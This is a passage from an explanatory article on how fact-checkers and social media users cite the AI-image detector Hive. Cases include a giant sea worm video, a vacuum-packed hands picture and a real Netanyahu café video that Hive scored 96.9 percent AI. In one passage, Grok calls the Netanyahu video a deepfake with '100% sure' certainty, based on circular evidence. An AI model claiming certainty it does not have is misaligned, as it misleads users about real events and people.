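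When fakes are more common, a larger share of the detector's flags are correct. If 5,000 of the 10,000 images were AI-generated, the same detector would flag 4,850 of them correctly and 50 real images wrongly, so 99 percent of its flags would be correct.

Gosselin calculated that if one published western blot in 200 were AI-generated, fewer than one in 100 of Hive's flags would be correct. Gosselin suggests that editors run the detector only on papers that already look suspicious, such as those by authors with several retractions. Fakes should be more common in that group, so a larger share of the flags would be correct. Fact-checkers already do something similar when they check photographs that readers have questioned, although they seldom know what share of those photographs are fake.

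## Viral images and videos in which Hive's score was cited

Fact-checkers usually publish a Hive score alongside other evidence that a picture or video is fake, but social media users sometimes post the score by itself. In March 2026, users tested an authentic video with Hive and posted the result, 96.9 percent, as proof that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead.

### Two routine fact-checks

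On November 3, 2026, an X user posted a video of an enormous worm rising from the sea behind a cruise ship and asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, what it was. Grok called it a "colossal deep-sea worm (or leviathan)". The fact-checking website Lead Stories reported in *FAKE Video Of Giant Sea Worm Emerging Behind Cruise Ship Is AI-Generated* (2026) that Hive rated the video 99.9 percent likely to contain AI-generated or deepfake content, and that Sightengine rated it 78 percent likely. Lead Stories also noted that the creature looks like a sandworm from the 2021 film *Dune*, and that a Google News search found no established outlet reporting such an incident.

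The video of a sea monster surfacing behind a cruise ship is clearly fake, even without a detector. But Lead Stories also said in its headline that AI made the video, and it based that claim almost entirely on the two scores. The resemblance to *Dune* is weak evidence for AI, since an artist could also have imitated the film with ordinary visual effects software. Lead Stories found neither the original upload nor the creator. If both detectors were wrong, the video would still be fake, but Lead Stories would be wrong about how it was made.

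On October 5, 2026, another X account posted a video of a large ship vanishing under a wave and wondered how people had ever crossed that ocean "with medieval technology". Real ships do meet huge waves, so common sense is less help in judging this video. A Lead Stories reporter uploaded the clip to Hive for *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (2026). Hive scored it 81.1 percent likely to be AI-generated and named Seedance 2 as the potential source. If that percentage is the same score the API returns, it is below Hive's suggested threshold of 0.9. Sightengine returned 99 percent, but it examined only the video's thumbnail.

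The better evidence came from a reverse image search, which turned up a copy posted on Instagram on March 14, almost seven months earlier. That post carries an AI label, and its caption says the footage is AI-generated. The caption also describes the clip as already viral, with about 8.9 million views, so the account probably did not make it and the label is secondhand. Still, someone had called the video AI-generated months before Lead Stories ran it through a detector, and the scores were consistent with that. The verdict would have been reasonable without Hive, though less certain.

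### Earlier cases and a picture with four Hive scores

Fact-checkers have cited Hive since at least 2023. In October of that year, a picture of a man carrying children through rubble spread on X during the war in Gaza. Check Your Fact rated it false in *Viral Image Purporting To Show Man Carrying Children Through Rubble In Palestine* (2023), citing a Hive scan and a media forensics expert. The article says the scan "reveals" that AI created the image, which presents an estimate as a finding. Sellers (2025) was more careful in *Image Of Keir Starmer Appearing To Enjoy Lobster Dinner Is AI-Generated*, giving Hive's score of 99.3 percent for the picture of the British prime minister. An AI expert also disputed that picture's authenticity.

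Hive gave a lower score to a picture of Donald Trump posing with Black female supporters. According to Check Your Fact's *Viral Image Of Trump Posing With Black Female Supporters Is AI-Generated* (2024), Hive scored it "only 73.3%" and named Stable Diffusion as the probable generator. The people in the picture had extra, missing or deformed fingers, which were better evidence than the score, and the reporter found no credible news report that included the picture. The article adds that grain or texture can make an AI image harder to detect, which is true in general, but it gives no sign that anyone had added grain to this picture. A reporter who takes a high score as confirmation and explains away a low one isn't really using the detector as a test.

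A picture from March 2024 seemed to show skinned human hands, vacuum-packed and for sale in a supermarket. One Facebook post of it had more than 6,000 shares. Thompson (2024), in the Lead Stories article *Image Of Human Hands Packaged For Sale As Meat Is NOT Real*, ran a copy from Facebook through Hive's browser extension and got a score of 3.5 percent, with the verdict "Not-AI-Generated". Thompson then found an older, cleaner copy on a Facebook page called Nik Art. This copy scored 11.3 percent at its normal size on the page and 78.3 percent when enlarged to fill the screen.

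The Quint's *No, This Image Does Not Show Human Hands, Meat Being Sold* reports that detectors disagreed about the image. Hive gave it a score of 40.1 percent and rated it not likely to be AI-generated, while three other tools rated it probably AI-generated. Of those three, only AI or Not gave a verdict without a score.

| Tool | Copy of the picture | Who ran the test | Score for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
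| Hive | Viral Facebook post | Thompson | 3.5% |
| Hive | Earlier copy, normal size | Thompson | 11.3% |
| Hive | Earlier copy, full screen | Thompson | 78.3% |
| Hive | Viral copy, not specified | The Quint | 40.1% |
| Illuminarty | Viral copy, not specified | The Quint | 78.7% |
| Is it AI | Viral copy, not specified | The Quint | 72.66% |

Thompson blamed the lowest score on damage from saving, resizing and reposting. The year before, Hive's chief executive had told The New York Times that resizing or distorting an image alters its pixels and loses the signal a detector needs, according to Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* (2023). The jump from 11.3 to 78.3 percent is stranger, because Thompson had changed only the picture's display size. Facebook probably supplied a bigger file for the full-screen view, which gave Hive more pixels to analyze.

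Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, determined the picture's origin without using a detector. It contacted the person who ran the Facebook page, who confirmed making the picture in Midjourney, supplied the prompt and shared other pictures generated from it. Those other pictures would be difficult to explain if the person had lied about making the first one.

Check Your Fact's *Facebook Image Purporting To Show Human Meat For Sale Is AI-Generated* (2024) also reported a "not likely" result from Hive. It still concluded that the image was AI-generated, citing Full Fact and Walter Scheirer, a forensics expert at the University of Notre Dame, who pointed to the nonsensical labels and the hands with four fingers. Lead Stories also disclosed all its scores, but its opening summary mentions only the 78.3 percent, so someone who read no further would think that Hive had easily detected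 the image.

### The Netanyahu café video

In the hands case, Hive missed a fake, and the fact-checkers identified it by other means. In the Netanyahu case, Hive flagged real content as fake, and the people citing the score had no interest in checking it.

Rumors that Netanyahu had died began to spread on March 9, 2026, during the second week of the US and Israeli war with Iran. Tuquero's (2026) article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traced them to a mix of real news, unrelated footage and fabricated images. People took a cancelled visit by American envoys and Netanyahu's absence from a meeting as evidence. When he gave a press briefing on March 12, users shared a frame in which he seemed to have six fingers on one hand, though he had five, and declared the briefing an AI fake. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared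 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and 17.

On March 15 Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café near Jerusalem. He ordered coffee, joked about the rumors and held up both hands to show his fingers. Viewers went through it frame by frame and said that the coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024.

Blachez and colleagues report that users shared the Netanyahu video next to a Hive result that called it "likely to be AI-Generated" with a probability of 96.9 percent. Anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts said this proved that Netanyahu had been killed. IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?* (2026) reproduces an X post from March 15 claiming that the video was 78.9 percent likely to be AI-generated. The text of the post doesn't name a tool, so there is no basis for attributing that figure to Hive.

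Grok gave a more confident answer than either. In replies quoted by Deccan Herald, it wrote that it was "100% sure" the video was a deepfake. Its evidence was that no such event had been reported and that the post it was replying under described the clip as unreleased AI technology, which was the accusation in question. It later partly reversed its assessment, according to The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026).

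Several pieces of evidence supported the video's authenticity. The café posted its own pictures of the visit. Tuquero compared the room with a video that a design studio had posted in September 2025, and the beams and shelves matched. That match is weaker evidence than the café's pictures, since a generator could in principle copy a room from published footage. V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione, computer scientists at Northwestern University, got mixed results when they analyzed Netanyahu's videos, but found that the date on the café's screen was in 2026. GetReal Security, a detection company co-founded by the forensics researcher Hany Farid, examined the sound and picture and found no sign of AI generation or manipulation.

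Chowdhury (2026) had the video checked again for *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, an article on the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. WITNESS, a human rights organization that specializes in video, passed it to three independent teams of experts, who used several kinds of detectors, including some that analyze lip movements, gaze and facial motion. None of the teams found significant evidence of AI manipulation. Some of their tools flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, but the experts attributed this to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. A layperson could have posted a screenshot of that warning alone as further proof that the video was fake.

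Blachez and colleagues suggest that Hive scored the video so high because someone had applied a filter or a light edit that slightly blurred the background. Similarly, the experts consulted by BOOM thought the blur and the smooth skin probably came from a phone's portrait mode. Both explanations are plausible, but neither article describes a test of them, such as running Hive on other portrait-mode videos from the same kind of phone. Hive flagged few of the lightly edited photographs in NewsGuard's audit, so a little blur does not usually trigger it. Another possible cause is compression, which the chief executive of ZeroGPT, a rival detector, told NewsGuard can cause authentic images to be flagged. Hive was in the best position to find the cause, but it did not answer two emails from NewsGuard about the video.

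Even a correct result would not have shown that Netanyahu was dead, because a living politician's office can also publish an AI video. Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies AI-generated media, told BOOM that proving a video on an official government account is AI-generated requires "a completely different level of proof" from proving it of a random TikTok video. AI fakes are presumably much rarer on official accounts than on TikTok, so a larger share of a detector's flags there would be false alarms.

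The corrections changed few doubters' minds. Netanyahu posted an outdoor video on March 16, and users claimed that a ring had vanished from his finger. Community Notes, the warnings that X users write and rate, labelled that video fake too. On March 17 he appeared in another video with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said that the president had asked him to make sure Netanyahu was okay. PolitiFact published its account that day and BOOM followed on March 20, but neither mentioned the Hive score. NewsGuard published an explanation of the score on May 8, almost eight weeks after the café video.

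### Whether and how to publish a score

The best argument for using detectors is that fact-checking is slow. According to a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), traditional fact-checking takes hours or days, while making a fake with AI takes minutes. A reporter can get a Hive score almost at once and use it to help decide which suspicious clips to investigate first.

The other argument is that readers can repeat the check. The news agency AFP says in *How we work*, its account of its fact-checking methods, that it wants readers to be able to follow the same steps. Anyone can upload the ship video to Hive's free page, but readers have no similar way to check an opinion emailed by a forensics expert. Repeating the check can show that the reporter quoted the score honestly, but not that the score is right. Anyone who had uploaded the same copy of the café video would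 probably have got the same wrong answer.

Guidance for journalists mostly accepts detectors as a first step, but not as the only check. AFP does not let its fact-checkers rely on a detector's result alone, and requires other checks such as a reverse image search. Celine Samson, who leads online verification at the Philippine fact-checking organization VERA Files (2025), has told her team never to base a fact-check on one tool. The EBU (2026) likewise considers detectors suitable for an initial check. CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) quotes Hive's website: "They said it couldn't be solved. We solved it." In the same article, Emmanuelle Saliba, a former television journalist who works for GetReal, calls her own company's product one "layer of confirmation," a more modest claim than sellers usually make.

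A second detector is of limited help. Three of the four detectors that The Quint tried were right about the hands, so a majority vote would have given the correct answer. But detectors trained on similar material can make the same mistake, and when they disagree, a reporter may pick the result that fits the story. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) describes a University of Mississippi experiment in which journalists sometimes relied too heavily on detectors, especially when the result matched their first instinct. When a result contradicted their other checks, they often became more uncertain, and some began to doubt details they had not questioned before.

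CJR also cites researchers at WITNESS, who tested Hive among other tools in February 2024 and found such percentages hard to interpret without knowing what a detector was trained on and when its developer last updated it. Readers of a fact-check know even less. A reporter who publishes a score should therefore say which copy of the file produced it, preferably with an archived link, and whether it was the whole video, a still or a screenshot. The article should also give the date of the scan and say whether the score is for AI generation or a face swap. If the reporter ran several copies, all the results belong in the article. For the supermarket picture, this would take two sentences:

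On March 27, 2024, Hive's browser extension scored the viral copy of the picture at 3.5 percent and an earlier copy at 11.3 percent. When the earlier copy was enlarged, its score rose to 78.3 percent. The person who posted the earlier copy told Full Fact they had made the picture in Midjourney.

A screenshot of a Hive score seldom shows which copy someone uploaded or whether they had cropped it first, and anyone with an image editor can change the number. Even a genuine screenshot can mislead, because the person posting it may have tried several copies and kept the result they liked. In March 2024, someone could have posted Hive's score of 3.5 percent to show that the hands were real, or its score of 78.3 percent to show that they were fake, without altering either screenshot.
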